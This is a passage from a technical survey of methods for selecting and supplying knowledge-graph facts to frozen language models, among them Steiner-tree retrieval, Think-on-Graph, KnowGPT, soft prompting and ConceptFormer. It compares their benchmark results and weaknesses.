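score(S) = Σ node prizes + Σ link prizes − C × (number of links in S)

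In the car example, suppose *k* = 3 and the similarity ranking gives "have license" a prize of 3, "car" 2 and "drive" 1. Links have no prizes in this example, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Nodes kept | Total prizes | Score with C = 0.5 | Score with C = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| have license | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| drive, have license | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| car, driving, drive, have license | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
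| all five | 6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

No unlisted connected piece scores higher than the best one in either column. At a cost of 0.5, the program keeps only the path from "car" to "have license" and drops the garage. It keeps "driving", which has no prize, because the path runs through it. KAPING's ranking scores each triple separately, so it could easily discard a connecting fact such as (driving, FormOf, drive). At a cost of 1.5, the best choice is "have license" alone, which gives the model no triples. The best choice changes from the path to this single node at a cost of 1.

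The result still depends on the similarity ranking. If "garage" had ranked third instead of "drive", its prize of 1 would have exceeded the 0.5 cost of including it, and the program would have kept all five nodes.

Finding the exact best tree can take too long on a large graph, so He and colleagues use a method whose running time grows almost in proportion to the graph's size. For WebQuestionsSP, they gave prizes to three nodes and five links and set the cost at 0.5. This cut the average graph from 1,371 nodes to 18, and its text from 100,627 tokens to 610.

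With a frozen Llama 2 model of 7 billion weights, the full G-Retriever system scored 70.49% on WebQuestionsSP, against 52.64% for KAPING. G-Retriever also trains a graph encoder, a network that turns the selected graph into a soft prompt. Without the encoder, its score fell to 54.62%, two points above KAPING. Without the retrieval step, it scored 63.84%. The retrieved tree therefore helped, but someone who can send only text to a model is unlikely to get most of the gain.

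The researchers also measured hallucination directly, using graphs that describe the objects in images. They asked the models to list the nodes and links that supported each answer, and checked 100 replies by hand. The share of replies in which every cited node and link existed rose from 8% for a baseline to 62% for G-Retriever. The baseline received the graph only as a learned vector, so having the graph as text may explain part of the improvement. G-Retriever still cited at least one node or link that didn't exist in 38% of its replies, although retrieval had reduced these graphs to five nodes on average.

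### Think-on-Graph

Neither PageRank nor the Steiner tree uses the language model's own judgement about which relation to follow. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, let the model make that choice at every hop. Their method is a beam search, which keeps a fixed number *N* of the most promising paths and extends each of them in turn. It works as follows:

1. The model picks out the main entities in the question.
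2. A program lists all the relations attached to those entities, and the model keeps the best *N*.
3. The program lists the entities that those relations lead to, and the model again keeps the best *N*.
4. The model judges whether the paths so far are enough to answer the question. If they are, it answers, and if not, the search continues from the new entities.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is which party has the majority in the country where Canberra is located. The model keeps the relations "capital of", "country" and "territory", which lead to Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. The graph has no "majority party" relation for Australia, so a fixed database query would return nothing. The model instead follows "prime minister" to Anthony Albanese and supplies Albanese's party from its own memory.

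The example shows the method's flexibility and a weakness in its grounding, because the fact that settles the answer doesn't come from the graph. If the search reaches its maximum depth without finding enough, the model answers entirely from memory. But the paths let a person see where an answer came from and correct a faulty triple.

The method needs no training but calls the model many times. With *N* paths and a depth of *D* hops, it makes at most 2ND + D + 1 calls, or 22 for the three paths and three hops that Sun and colleagues used. A variant picks the entities at random after the model has chosen the relations, which lowers the maximum to ND + D + 1, or 13 calls. With GPT-4, this variant did slightly better on ComplexWebQuestions, at 69.5% against 67.6%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from choosing relations.

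With ChatGPT on WebQuestionsSP, the full method reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for step-by-step prompting without a graph. On a set of single-hop questions, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 53.6%. Both tests used Freebase. *Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that letting a model select each action on the graph worked better than automatic exploration on most of its datasets.

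This kind of search would probably work less well on ConceptNet. Freebase has thousands of specific relations, whose names often indicate where they lead. A model searching ConceptNet would often have to decide whether to follow the much vaguer RelatedTo relation.

### KnowGPT

*KnowGPT* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses ConceptNet. It trains a small network to search it for paths, so the language model doesn't have to evaluate each step. The system then chooses how to present the paths for each question. The language model, GPT-3.5, stays frozen and receives only text.

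The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. It starts at a concept from the question and moves to a neighbouring node at each step. The network's input consists of the embedding of the current node and the difference between that embedding and the target's. The target is a concept taken from one of the candidate answers. The reward has three parts:

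- +1 if the path reaches the target within a fixed number of steps, and −1 if it doesn't
- the average cosine similarity between the path so far and the question, after a fixed matrix has mapped the path into the same space as the question
- 1 divided by the length of the path

The last part favours short paths. The three-hop path from "car" to "have license" would score 1/3, while a direct link would score 1. The FormOf step between "driving" and "drive" lowers the score as much as any other step, although it adds no information about cars.

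KnowGPT also has a simpler extraction method as a fallback, because its learned search often fails where the graph has few links. This method collects the concepts in the question and the candidate answers, adds nodes on two-hop paths between them, keeps the 200 most relevant nodes and takes all the links among those. KnowGPT can present the output of either method as raw triples, as sentences or as a description organised around a central node, which makes six combinations.

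A bandit algorithm chooses among the six. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because the algorithm has to learn which option pays best by trying them. For a question with embedding **c**, it picks the combination *i* with the highest value of

**c** · **α**ᵢ + βᵢ

The vector **α**ᵢ comes from a regression on earlier questions, with a reward of 1 if GPT-3.5 answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. The term βᵢ is larger for combinations tried less often on similar questions, so the algorithm keeps exploring them.

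CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday multiple-choice questions with five options each. The researchers tested KnowGPT on 1,241 labelled questions that they had held out from training.

| Facts from ConceptNet | Format | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| None, GPT-3.5 | – | 71.0 |
| Two-hop subgraph | Raw triples | 70.1 |
| Two-hop subgraph | Graph description | 71.5 |
| Two-hop subgraph | Sentences | 73.9 |
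| Learned paths | Raw triples | 76.9 |
| Learned paths | Graph description | 79.3 |
| Learned paths | Sentences | 80.0 |
| Full KnowGPT | Chosen by the bandit | 81.8 |
| None, GPT-4 | – | 78.6 |

The two-hop subgraph barely helped. As raw triples, it lowered the score by 0.9 points, or about 11 questions, which is too small a drop to establish harm but shows no benefit. Replacing the subgraph with learned paths raised accuracy by 6.1 points when the facts were written as sentences and by 6.8 when they were raw triples. Changing raw triples to sentences added 3 to 4 points, so the choice of facts mattered about twice as much as their format.

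In KAPING, by contrast, raw triples worked as well as sentences or better for some models. One possible reason for the difference is that a ConceptNet path can pass through several loosely related words, and a sentence may make the connection easier to follow.

The bandit's choice added another 1.8 points, or about 22 questions. Zhang and colleagues also compared the formats by question type. Raw triples did best on simple questions, at 94.12%, and sentences did best on multi-hop questions, at 82.98%. On questions that required combining many facts, graph descriptions scored 78.95% and raw triples only 42.10%. These percentages fit groups of 34, 47 and 19 questions, so the comparison probably covered just 100. On those figures, using sentences throughout would get 78 questions right, and using the best format for each type would get 86. The bandit's gain in the main test was much smaller,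 so either it chose imperfectly or there was less to gain than in this small sample.

GPT-3.5 with KnowGPT scored 3.2 points higher than GPT-4 alone. On the medical test MedQA, where KnowGPT used a medical graph, it cost $6.64 in model fees, compared with $29.77 for GPT-4. The prompts averaged 348 tokens, and training took about five and a half hours. Both models are now old, and the study did not test KnowGPT with GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether the paths would help a stronger model.

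On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, adding facts from ConceptNet raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 60.0% to 92.4%. Most of that gain came from the plain two-hop subgraph, which raised accuracy to 86.5% when written as sentences. The 60.0% baseline looks low, since the much smaller 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 73.0% without a graph in the same study. Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers prompted GPT-3.5.

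A larger problem is that KnowGPT searches for paths to the candidate answers. Like the second PageRank calculation, it uses these answers as targets, which makes irrelevant branches much easier to reject. If a user asks for a paragraph about road safety, there are no candidate answers, and the network's input can't be computed in the same form. One could ask the model to draft an answer and use the draft's concepts as targets, but the search might then find a path that supports a wrong draft.

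A path to a candidate also doesn't show that the candidate is right. In CommonsenseQA, several of the options for a question often have the same ConceptNet relation to its main concept, so the search can reach wrong options as well as the right one, and GPT-3.5 still has to choose between them. ConceptNet also fits this test unusually well because the questions were built from it.

The system needs labelled questions too, because the bandit learns from whether GPT-3.5 answered correctly. In open-ended writing, a reply may contain a dozen statements, and someone would have to check them before the bandit could receive a reward. KnowGPT's results are good evidence that careful selection makes ConceptNet more useful, but only in multiple-choice tests.

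### Looking ahead without a target

A step-by-step search without a target can discard the right branch before reaching the evidence for keeping it. *Foresight-over-Graph* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "Which song performed by singer A won award B?" At the first hop, every neighbour of the singer is a song, and all look equally relevant because the award appears only at the second hop. A beam search that keeps three songs out of a hundred at the first hop has probably already discarded the answer.

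Their system, FoG, explores further before it discards most triples. A language model first breaks the question into smaller ones. A trained network then explores up to three hops and discards only triples that score 0.1 or less. It passes information back from the most distant nodes to those near the start, so that a song linked to the award gains relevance from it. The network then scores all the triples again, and the language model receives only those above 0.7. The model saves the useful ones, proposes an answer and writes new sub-questions if it needs to continue.

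With GPT-4 on ComplexWebQuestions, FoG's answers included a correct one for 87.44% of questions. The best earlier system, also with GPT-4, scored 75.0%, and Think-on-Graph scored 69.5%. The paper's headline gain of 16.58% is relative, and the absolute gain is 12.4 percentage points. With GPT-4o, removing the backward step lowered FoG's score from 87.03% to 78.61%, which supports the idea that early pruning had been losing answers.

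FoG needed an average of 2.8 model calls per question, while Think-on-Graph needed 22.6 in Hong and colleagues' measurements. (That is slightly more than the limit of 22 in the *Think-on-Graph* paper, so Hong and colleagues may have counted calls differently.) FoG also reduced the input from about 8,200 tokens to 3,500. However, someone must first train its scoring network on questions labelled with the correct path through the graph. FoG can recover triples that this network scored too low, but not those that the language model wrongly rejected, because it hides rejected triples permanently.

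### Training a model to select

In *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering*, Jin, Yan and colleagues (2026) train a language model to trim a Steiner tree. On WebQuestionsSP, the trained model reduced the tree from an average of 31.75 nodes to 12.79 and still covered a similar share of the correct answers, 67.84%. A Steiner tree built to about that smaller size covered 51.76%.

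The selector helped only after it was trained. An untrained selector covered only 26.26% of the correct answers, and the whole system scored 68.37% with it, compared with 72.50% with no selector and 76.97% with the trained one. The model that wrote the final answers was also fine-tuned, so the gain may differ for a frozen model. Still, the result suggests that asking a model that hasn't been trained for the task to "pick the relevant facts", then deleting the rest, can make answers worse.

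The trained selector also sometimes named nodes that weren't in its input tree. Jin and colleagues kept these in the prompt because they raised coverage from 64.19% to 67.84%. Some of these nodes are correct answers, but they come from the selector's parameters rather than the retrieved graph. The answering model can't distinguish these nodes from retrieved ones, so it could treat the selector's hallucinations as evidence.

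### Recent methods compared

Selection methods are hard to compare when each study uses a different language model. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving facts from several methods to the same seven frozen open-weight models (3 to 32 billion parameters), with the same prompt. One of the methods was SubgraphRAG, which *Simple Is Effective* (2024) introduced for models without fine-tuning. SubgraphRAG scores triples with a small trained network, and it supplied up to 100 of them in the 2026 comparison.

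The researchers' own method finds the ten training questions most similar to the new one and looks up the sequence of relations that answers each of them. It then scores each sequence by the number of questions it answers, giving more weight to more similar questions. If one sequence receives at least 60% of the total weight, the program follows it. For "who did vladimir lenin marry?", 89% of the weight went to a sequence that leads from Lenin to a marriage record and from there to Nadezhda Krupskaya. For ComplexWebQuestions, the method uses the 20 most similar questions and requires 80%.

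The table gives average results with facts from Freebase. An answer is "fully correct" if it contains all the right entities and no others.

| Facts in the prompt | WebQuestionsSP, fully correct, % | WebQuestionsSP, at least one correct, % | Tokens per question | ComplexWebQuestions, fully correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop neighbourhood, up to 300 facts | 24.8 | 51.6 | 6,557 | – |
| Most similar facts | 21.6 | 46.9 | 424 | – |
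| KAPING | 28.5 | 52.6 | 311 | 10.4 |
| Think-on-Graph | 29.0 | 63.3 | 5,676 | – |
| SubgraphRAG | 43.9 | 78.6 | 2,139 | 27.0 |
| Voted relation sequence | 54.1 | 77.0 | 414 | 27.3 |
| Labelled correct path | 64.6 | 87.1 | 425 | 35.2 |

The token counts are for WebQuestionsSP and include every call a method makes. The one-hop result covers six models because the facts didn't fit into the seventh model's input.

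A short prompt was not enough by itself. The share of fully correct answers was 21.6% with the "most similar facts" and 54.1% with the voted sequence, although both supplied the same number of facts. Similarity to the question appears to be a poor guide to whether a set of facts is sufficient to answer it. Selection also isn't the only obstacle, because the models were fully correct only 64.6% of the time even with the labelled path, although that path was missing for 125 of the 1,628 questions.

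The best method depends on the model that reads the facts. On ComplexWebQuestions, the voted sequences matched SubgraphRAG on average with about a quarter of the tokens, but stronger models scored 3.5 to 7.6 points higher with SubgraphRAG's longer lists. This fits Canedo's finding that newer models can ignore irrelevant triples. A short selection is therefore probably best for a small model or a tight budget.

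Voting needs training questions labelled with the right relations. When Jwa and colleagues replaced those labels with the shortest paths between each question's entities and its answers, the share of fully correct answers on WebQuestionsSP fell from 54.1% to 47.4%. With these substitute labels, the method also did worse than SubgraphRAG on all three measures on ComplexWebQuestions. Voting also works poorly on unfamiliar questions. For the 63 test questions whose relation sequences never appeared in training, it found a sequence that led to an answer for only four, and all four answers were wrong.

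Complicated selection methods can also be slow. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that some methods take more than 600 seconds to find a subgraph in a dense graph, which is too slow for a chat service. They also cite a system that ran 6.68 times faster by storing subgraphs for reuse.

The results for FoG, SubgraphRAG and voted sequences come from factual graphs, and all three methods were trained on questions with known answers or paths. To use them with ConceptNet, a developer would need similar training data for everyday questions. CommonsenseQA could supply some, but it labels only the correct option, not the path that justifies it. Personalized PageRank, the Steiner tree and Think-on-Graph don't need such labels. Of these, the Steiner tree is probably the easiest to try first, since it uses the question's wording and makes no extra calls to the language model.

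## Guiding a frozen model with a pruned set of concepts

Instead of whole triples, a system can give the model only the concepts in them, without the relations. For the earlier question about the spare blanket, the prompt might then be:

> Related concepts: closet, bed, keeping warm.  
> Where do people usually keep a spare blanket?

The list of concepts is shorter than three sentences and needs no templates. It suits tasks such as describing a scene or continuing a story, where the model needs ideas about what to include more than particular facts. A program finds and prunes the concepts much as it does triples.

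Dropping the relation labels loses information, however. ConceptNet links "hot" to "cold" with the relation Antonym, and without that label "cold" looks no different from a synonym. Dropping the labels also removes the direction of each relation. The triple (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license) becomes "drive, have license", and the model has to infer that the licence comes first, which a large model can usually do for everyday matters.

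A larger problem for reducing hallucination is that a list of concepts doesn't specify how they are related. The triple (towel, UsedFor, drying dishes) supports a particular statement, but "towel, dishes" fits both "people dry dishes with towels" and "people wrap dishes in towels". A checker could test whether an answer mentions the listed concepts, but couldn't use the list to verify the answer's claims about them. The list can steer the model towards the right subject, but the model still generates its statements about that subject from its weights.

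### Predicting the next photograph with A-CAP

Vo, Luong and colleagues (2023), in *A-CAP*, used ConceptNet in this way to help a frozen captioning model, VinVL. Their system, A-CAP, receives four photographs from an event, in order, and writes a caption for a fifth that it doesn't see. It works as follows:

1. An image recognition service names ten concepts in each photograph, or 40 in all.
2. A program collects the concepts within two hops of these in ConceptNet, usually more than 400.
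3. A scoring network built on RoBERTa, an older language model, estimates how relevant each new concept is to the photographs, and the program keeps the best 60.
4. The program joins any two of the 100 concepts that ConceptNet links, ignoring the relation and its direction. It also joins related concepts in neighbouring photographs, to preserve the order of events.
5. A trained graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph, updates the vector for each concept.
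6. VinVL receives the 100 concept vectors, together with 100 vectors that describe regions of the photographs, and writes the caption.

In step 5, each concept *i* receives a weighted sum of the vectors of its neighbours and itself:

êᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ eⱼW

Here eⱼ is the vector of concept *j*, W is a learned matrix, and the weight αᵢⱼ depends on how well the vectors of *i* and *j* match after learned transformations. The calculation does not use the relation between the two concepts, so an antonym can influence a concept as much as a synonym can.

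The researchers trained the graph network for four hours on a single graphics card and left VinVL unchanged. Their data came from VIST, a collection of photo albums in which people wrote a sentence for each of five pictures. The last sentence served as the correct caption. The test set had 5,050 examples.

The main measure was SPICE, which scores how well a caption's content matches that of a human caption. A-CAP scored 20.1, compared with 13.8 for VinVL after ordinary training on the same task. For four photographs of a hockey game, VinVL's caption described the teams eating outside after a ceremony. A-CAP's caption, "the goalie caught the puck as it passed the goalie", was about hockey but got the outcome wrong, because the human caption described a player scoring the only goal.

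A version of VinVL that received the fifth photograph scored only 16.9, less than A-CAP, which had to predict what the photograph showed. Better prediction can't easily explain A-CAP's higher score. The researchers trained the comparison systems for only a few epochs (passes through the data), so these baselines may be weaker than they could have been.

### Why too many concepts did harm

Vo and colleagues then varied how many concepts they added from ConceptNet. The table also gives CLIPScore, which measures how well a caption fits an image, in this case the hidden fifth photograph.

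| Concepts added | SPICE | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2 | 43.1 |
| 60 | 20.1 | 65.2 |
| 100 | 15.7 | 48.6 |
| 200 | 5.4 | 16.7 |
| 400 | 5.8 | 15.3 |

The researchers describe the result with 100 concepts as close to the best, but its SPICE score is closer to the score with no concepts from the graph. With 200 or more concepts, the captions were far worse than with none.

Their explanation is that irrelevant concepts made the input too noisy for the model to find the essential information. This may happen because the program adds concepts in order of relevance, so each batch is less related to the photographs than the last. The graph network then mixes each concept with its neighbours, so a poor addition can also alter the vectors of things that are in the photographs. With 400 additions, the input has 440 concept vectors, only 40 of them for concepts detected in the photographs,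 and 100 vectors for image regions. VinVL's weights are fixed, so it can't learn to give the concepts less attention.

The best number probably depends on the model, since far longer lists of triples did no harm to the newer models that Canedo tested.

When the researchers removed the graph network and gave VinVL the concepts' original vectors, SPICE fell to 14.5, almost the same as with no added concepts. The run with no added concepts presumably still used the network, so neither the network nor the concepts helped much without the other. But removing the network also removed most of the training for the task, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of ConceptNet's links.

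None of these scores measures hallucination. SPICE compares a caption with what one person wrote, so a sensible prediction can score badly. For a wedding, A-CAP predicted that the couple would cut the cake, but the next photograph showed a night scene. The task requires the model to describe something that isn't in its input, so a strict test of faithfulness would count almost every good answer as a hallucination. If the task were to describe the four input photographs, adding 60 concepts that the recogniser had not detected might well lead the model to mention things that weren't there.

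### Graph Neural Prompting

The vectors that A-CAP gives to VinVL are a form of soft prompt. *Graph Neural Prompting with Large Language Models* (Tian, Song and colleagues, 2024) applies soft prompts to multiple-choice questions, using ConceptNet for everyday questions and UMLS, a medical graph, for medical ones. Its five-part system compresses a piece of the graph into a single vector and places it before the question.

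**Retrieval.** For each answer option, a program matches words in the question and the option to nodes, then collects everything within two hops.

**Graph encoder.** A graph neural network gives each node a vector that reflects its neighbours, much as in A-CAP.

**Pooling.** The system compares each node with the words of the input, then averages the nodes into one vector. If H holds the node vectors, T the word vectors after a learned transformation and *d* their length, the comparison is

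H′ = softmax(HTᵀ / √d) T

The softmax turns each node's similarities to the words into weights that add up to 1. In this formula, each row of H′ is a weighted average of the word vectors, and the graph affects only the weights. The method selects what is relevant to the question, but it can add little information about facts that the question doesn't mention.

**Projector.** A small network converts the result into a vector of the length that the language model uses for words.

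**Link prediction.** During training, the researchers hide some of the graph's links, and the system has to distinguish them from random false ones. It scores a possible triple by

φ(h, r, t) = Σₖ hₖ rₖ tₖ

where h, r and t are the vectors for the head, relation and tail. This exercise uses relation labels but not direction, because swapping h and t leaves the sum unchanged. It would give (dog, HasA, tail) and (tail, HasA, dog) the same score.

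Training minimises the error on the questions plus a fraction of the error on the hidden links. The language model, FLAN-T5 from Google, stays frozen. The table gives the accuracy of its 11-billion-weight version on the four tests that used ConceptNet. "Prompt tuning" means a soft prompt trained for each test without a graph.

| Help given to the frozen model | OpenBookQA | ARC | PIQA | RiddleSense |
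|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.80 | 68.93 | 56.58 | 61.37 |
| One-hop triples as text (KAPING) | 60.00 | 56.65 | 52.99 | 47.65 |
| Prompt tuning | 78.80 | 74.85 | 61.26 | 61.37 |
| Graph Neural Prompting | 87.20 | 78.20 | 63.66 | 70.98 |

OpenBookQA and ARC contain science questions, PIQA asks about handling physical objects and RiddleSense consists of riddles.

Graph Neural Prompting beat prompt tuning by an average of 5.9 percentage points on these four tests. The paper's headline gain of 13.5% is relative and also covers two medical tests. Accuracy on one of them, BioASQ, rose from 65.04% to 90.24%, so the medical graph accounts for much of that gain.

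ConceptNet triples written as text lowered accuracy on all four tests, by 11.6 points on average, a much worse result than KAPING's on factual graphs. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant facts. In one of their examples, the question is how best to guess a baby's eye colour, and the correct option involves family genealogy records. ConceptNet links "babies" to "family", "record" and "genealogy", but the retrieved part of the graph also contains "round" and "nursery". The model chose the random-guess option with prompt tuning and the genealogy records with Graph Neural Prompting.

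The researchers also tried a graph network that represents relations explicitly. Accuracy fell in seven of eight comparisons and stayed the same in the other. On the ConceptNet tests, the drops ranged from 0.36 to 2 points. When a model only has to choose an option, relation labels may therefore matter less than they seem to. The study didn't test the different task of writing a sentence about how two things are related.

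The gain nearly disappears when one trains the language model itself. Without a graph, LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's layers, averaged 76.9% on the four tests. Adding Graph Neural Prompting raised this to 77.7%.

### ConceptFormer

Graph Neural Prompting makes a new vector for every question. *ConceptFormer* instead uses vectors for individual Wikidata entities, so a program can compute them once and store them in a table. When a prompt mentions Albert Einstein, the program looks up Einstein's vectors and inserts them after the name.

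The system makes each vector from an entity and up to 100 of its direct neighbours. It weights each neighbour using the neighbour and the relation that leads to it, then adds the weighted neighbours together. The relation label affects the neighbour's weight but isn't part of the sum. Between one and 20 copies of this mechanism run in parallel, and each produces one vector for the entity.

The researchers trained the system with the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which has about 100 million weights. They cut each sentence off just before the tail of the triple it expressed and trained the vectors to make the missing words more likely. In a sentence about Albert Einstein's facial hair, for example, the missing words were "walrus moustache". Training began with 21.5 million sentences another model had written from Wikidata triples and continued with 6.4 million snippets from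 Wikipedia. The test sentences were about entities that were not the subject of any training sentence.

The table shows Hit@1 and Hit@10 as percentages. When the missing words take up several tokens, the answer counts as a hit only if every token is the model's top choice (Hit@1) or among its top ten (Hit@10).

| Model and help | Synthetic, Hit@1 | Synthetic, Hit@10 | Wikipedia, Hit@1 | Wikipedia, Hit@10 |
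|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, none | 1.3 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 19.5 |
| GPT-2, facts as text | 8.3 | 41.3 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| GPT-2, 1 vector | 10.0 | 28.8 | 33.3 | 61.1 |
| GPT-2, 15 vectors | 16.2 | 38.2 | 46.7 | 72.5 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), none | 4.1 | 24.5 | 39.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), facts as text | 25.6 | 72.2 | 55.3 | 90.6 |

With 15 vectors, GPT-2 almost matched Llama 2 on the Wikipedia sentences, although Llama 2 is more than 50 times its size. The text version used an average of 130 tokens per entity and up to 800 for famous ones.

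The comparison with written facts favors the vectors, because the researchers trained them on millions of sentences like those in the tests, while GPT-2 received the written facts without any such training. Part of the vectors' gain may come from learning how these sentences usually continue. Even so, written facts scored slightly higher than 15 vectors on Hit@10 for the synthetic sentences (41.3% against 38.2%). Written facts also helped Llama 2 a great deal, but the study didn't test the vectors with it or any other larger model.

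Real questions were much harder. On 2,463 questions from WebQuestionsSP, GPT-2 with ten vectors had a Hit@1 of 7.6% and a Hit@5 of 28.3%, compared with zero on both without help. The vectors helped, but a system whose first choice is wrong more than nine times in ten would still hallucinate very often.

ConceptNet would suit a stored table because the graph no longer changes. But its nodes are words, so a single vector for "spare" would mix the meaning in "spare blanket" with the bowling score. A model can ignore an irrelevant sentence about bowling more easily than it can separate two meanings within one vector.

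### The Graph Language

Pirrò's GRALAN gives the frozen model more of the graph's structure. It searches outward from the concepts in a question, prioritizing relations similar to those the question asks about. A graph network with separate weights for each relation then encodes the resulting subgraph as vectors. The language model receives the question, one vector for the whole subgraph, and vectors for the five most relevant nodes. A trained classifier uses the model's final internal state to select a node as the answer.

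On the same four ConceptNet tests, GRALAN averaged 85.3% with the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5. The best earlier system, Q-KGR, scored 85.2% but also trained LoRA layers inside the model. The main finding is that a frozen model can match a partly trained one if the attached parts are good enough.

GRALAN's lead over frozen Graph Neural Prompting is larger, at about ten points, but most of it comes from PIQA, where GRALAN scored 89.65% and Graph Neural Prompting 63.66%. GRALAN and Q-KGR build one subgraph from all the answer options, while Graph Neural Prompting builds a separate one for each option, which may partly explain the gap.

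Pirrò also reports that GRALAN beat Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 on ComplexWebQuestions, 70.23% to 67.6%. But its lead over a Think-on-Graph variant that picks entities at random was less than one percentage point, and the two systems used different graphs.

Searching three hops from the starting concepts worked best, and a fourth hop lowered accuracy. Combining the classifier with the language model's prediction also beat the language model alone, by about 5% on the hardest set of Freebase questions.

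The classifier can't invent a node, which rules out one kind of hallucination, but it can choose the wrong node. GRALAN's experiments measured whether it chose correctly. They included no free text, so they couldn't count false statements.

### Whether the vectors carry the graph

A soft prompt can improve accuracy without conveying any facts. Training may just find a vector that prepares the model for the task, as ordinary prompt tuning does. Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues tested this in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) with G-Retriever, which gives a frozen model the retrieved graph both as text and as one vector.

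They found that the vectors for different questions were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 on WebQuestionsSP. They then replaced parts of the input while keeping the trained weights fixed, and also trained a version whose vector never depended on a graph.

| Input | WebQuestionsSP, % |
|---|---|
| Text and the question's own vector | 70.33 |
| Text and a vector from another graph | 69.78 |
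| Text and the average vector | 68.49 |
| Text and a trained constant vector | 71.25 |
| The question's own vector, no graph text | 41.34 |

Rerunning the same model changed the score by about a point, so the researchers disregarded differences of less than two. By that standard, a vector from the wrong graph worked as well as one from the right graph. The model still needed a nonzero vector, because replacing it with zeros lowered the score by at least 59 points on each of the three test sets.

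This changes how to interpret G-Retriever's original result, in which accuracy fell sharply without the graph encoder. The encoder helped, apparently by producing a generally useful prompt, while the model received the facts as text.

Di Francesco and colleagues link the collapse to two causes. The text already supplied the graph, so training did little to keep the vectors different. The projector also used a sigmoid function, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1 and removed much of the variation in the encoder's output. When the researchers trained the encoder separately and changed the projector, the vectors became distinct, but the effect on accuracy was mixed. Accuracy on WebQuestionsSP stayed about the same, at 69.90%. On questions about images, the model now relied on the graph vector, but accuracy fell from 81.35% to 72.50%. With another language model, Qwen2.5, the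 new method raised accuracy on WebQuestionsSP from 57.13% to 65.79%, and using the wrong graph's vector lowered it by 2.09 points.

*A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion using invented underground railway maps. Some questions required only looking up a fact, and others involved finding a route or counting stations. All the systems received the map as text. Those with a graph encoder did no better than one with a plain soft prompt, even on route questions, and G-Retriever did worse.

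The result differed when the text lacked information that the graph contained. On Cora, a test of classifying academic papers, a soft prompt with only a paper's text scored 28.69%, and a system with a graph encoder scored 86.72%. But a simple classifier attached to the graph vectors did nearly as well as the whole system, so the language model contributed little.

Graph Neural Prompting and ConceptFormer don't give the model the graph as text, so their vectors have to carry more of its information. Graph Neural Prompting is also trained on link prediction, which encourages it to preserve the graph's structure. Neither study tests its trained system with another question's graph or another entity's vectors, which would be the most useful control, so it isn't clear how much of their gains comes from the facts in the graph.

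### Concepts as plain words

Ordinary words avoid this uncertainty, because a person can read exactly what the model received. *CONCAP* (Ibrahim, Ramos and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) used a list of words to help a model write image captions in 36 languages. The words came from a vocabulary rather than a knowledge graph. A model that represents images and text in the same space compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and the program keeps the ten closest words. The prompt lists these words after "This image might contain" and also includes four captions from similar images.

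The researchers measured CIDEr, which scores the overlap between a caption's word sequences and those in human captions. The average score was 26.9 without retrieval, 30.3 with the words, 31.4 with the captions and 34.2 with both. The words and captions complement each other because a retrieved caption supplies fluent wording but may get details wrong, such as the colour of a bus, and the word list can correct or fill in some of the content.

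The number of words mattered less in CONCAP than in A-CAP. In a smaller test on four languages, CIDEr was 58.5 with four words, 60.6 with ten and 60.2 with 20. A list of 20 is still short, and CONCAP searches for words that match the picture, whereas A-CAP adds concepts that may not be visible.

When Ibrahim and colleagues expanded the vocabulary with words from a collection with more varied cultural content, the program chose worse words, and the score for words alone fell from 30.3 to 28.6. In a test on 200 images of Arab culture, words that a person selected raised CIDEr from 13.9 to 17.9, but only early in training. With more training, the model became less likely to use unfamiliar words, even when they were in its prompt.

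CONCAP's language model isn't strictly frozen, because the researchers trained LoRA layers inside it. Its results therefore don't show how well a word list would work with an unmodified model. A-CAP's results don't show this either, because it used a different model and task and supplied its concepts as vectors.

### Which methods need access to the model

Researchers need access to a language model's weights to train a soft prompt, even though the weights stay frozen. They have to calculate how a small change in each of the prompt's vectors would alter the probability of the correct answer, and that calculation runs backwards through every layer of the model.

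| System | Graph | What the model receives | Can the input pass through a text-only interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-CAP | ConceptNet | One vector per concept | No |
| Graph Neural Prompting | ConceptNet or UMLS | One vector for the subgraph | No |
| ConceptFormer | Wikidata | 1 to 20 vectors per entity | No |
| GRALAN | ConceptNet and factual graphs | Vectors for the subgraph and five nodes | No, and a classifier must read the model's internal state |
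| CONCAP | None | Ten words and four captions | Yes, if the interface also accepts images |

Someone using a commercial model through a text-only interface could still put a pruned list of ConceptNet concepts in the prompt, but this would leave out the graph network that A-CAP needed for most of its gain.

*Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) proposes a way around the restriction. A small open model receives the soft prompt and puts what it has learned from the graph into ordinary language, which a closed model can read. The closed model needs no modification, but it depends on the small model's description of the graph, and any hallucination in that description enters its prompt as evidence. Di Francesco and colleagues found that the vectors in their version of this system also collapsed, so the small model may receive less information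 from the graph than intended.

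## Checking and steering the output with the graph

A fact in the prompt makes some answers more likely but rules none out, because it only shifts the probabilities of the next tokens.

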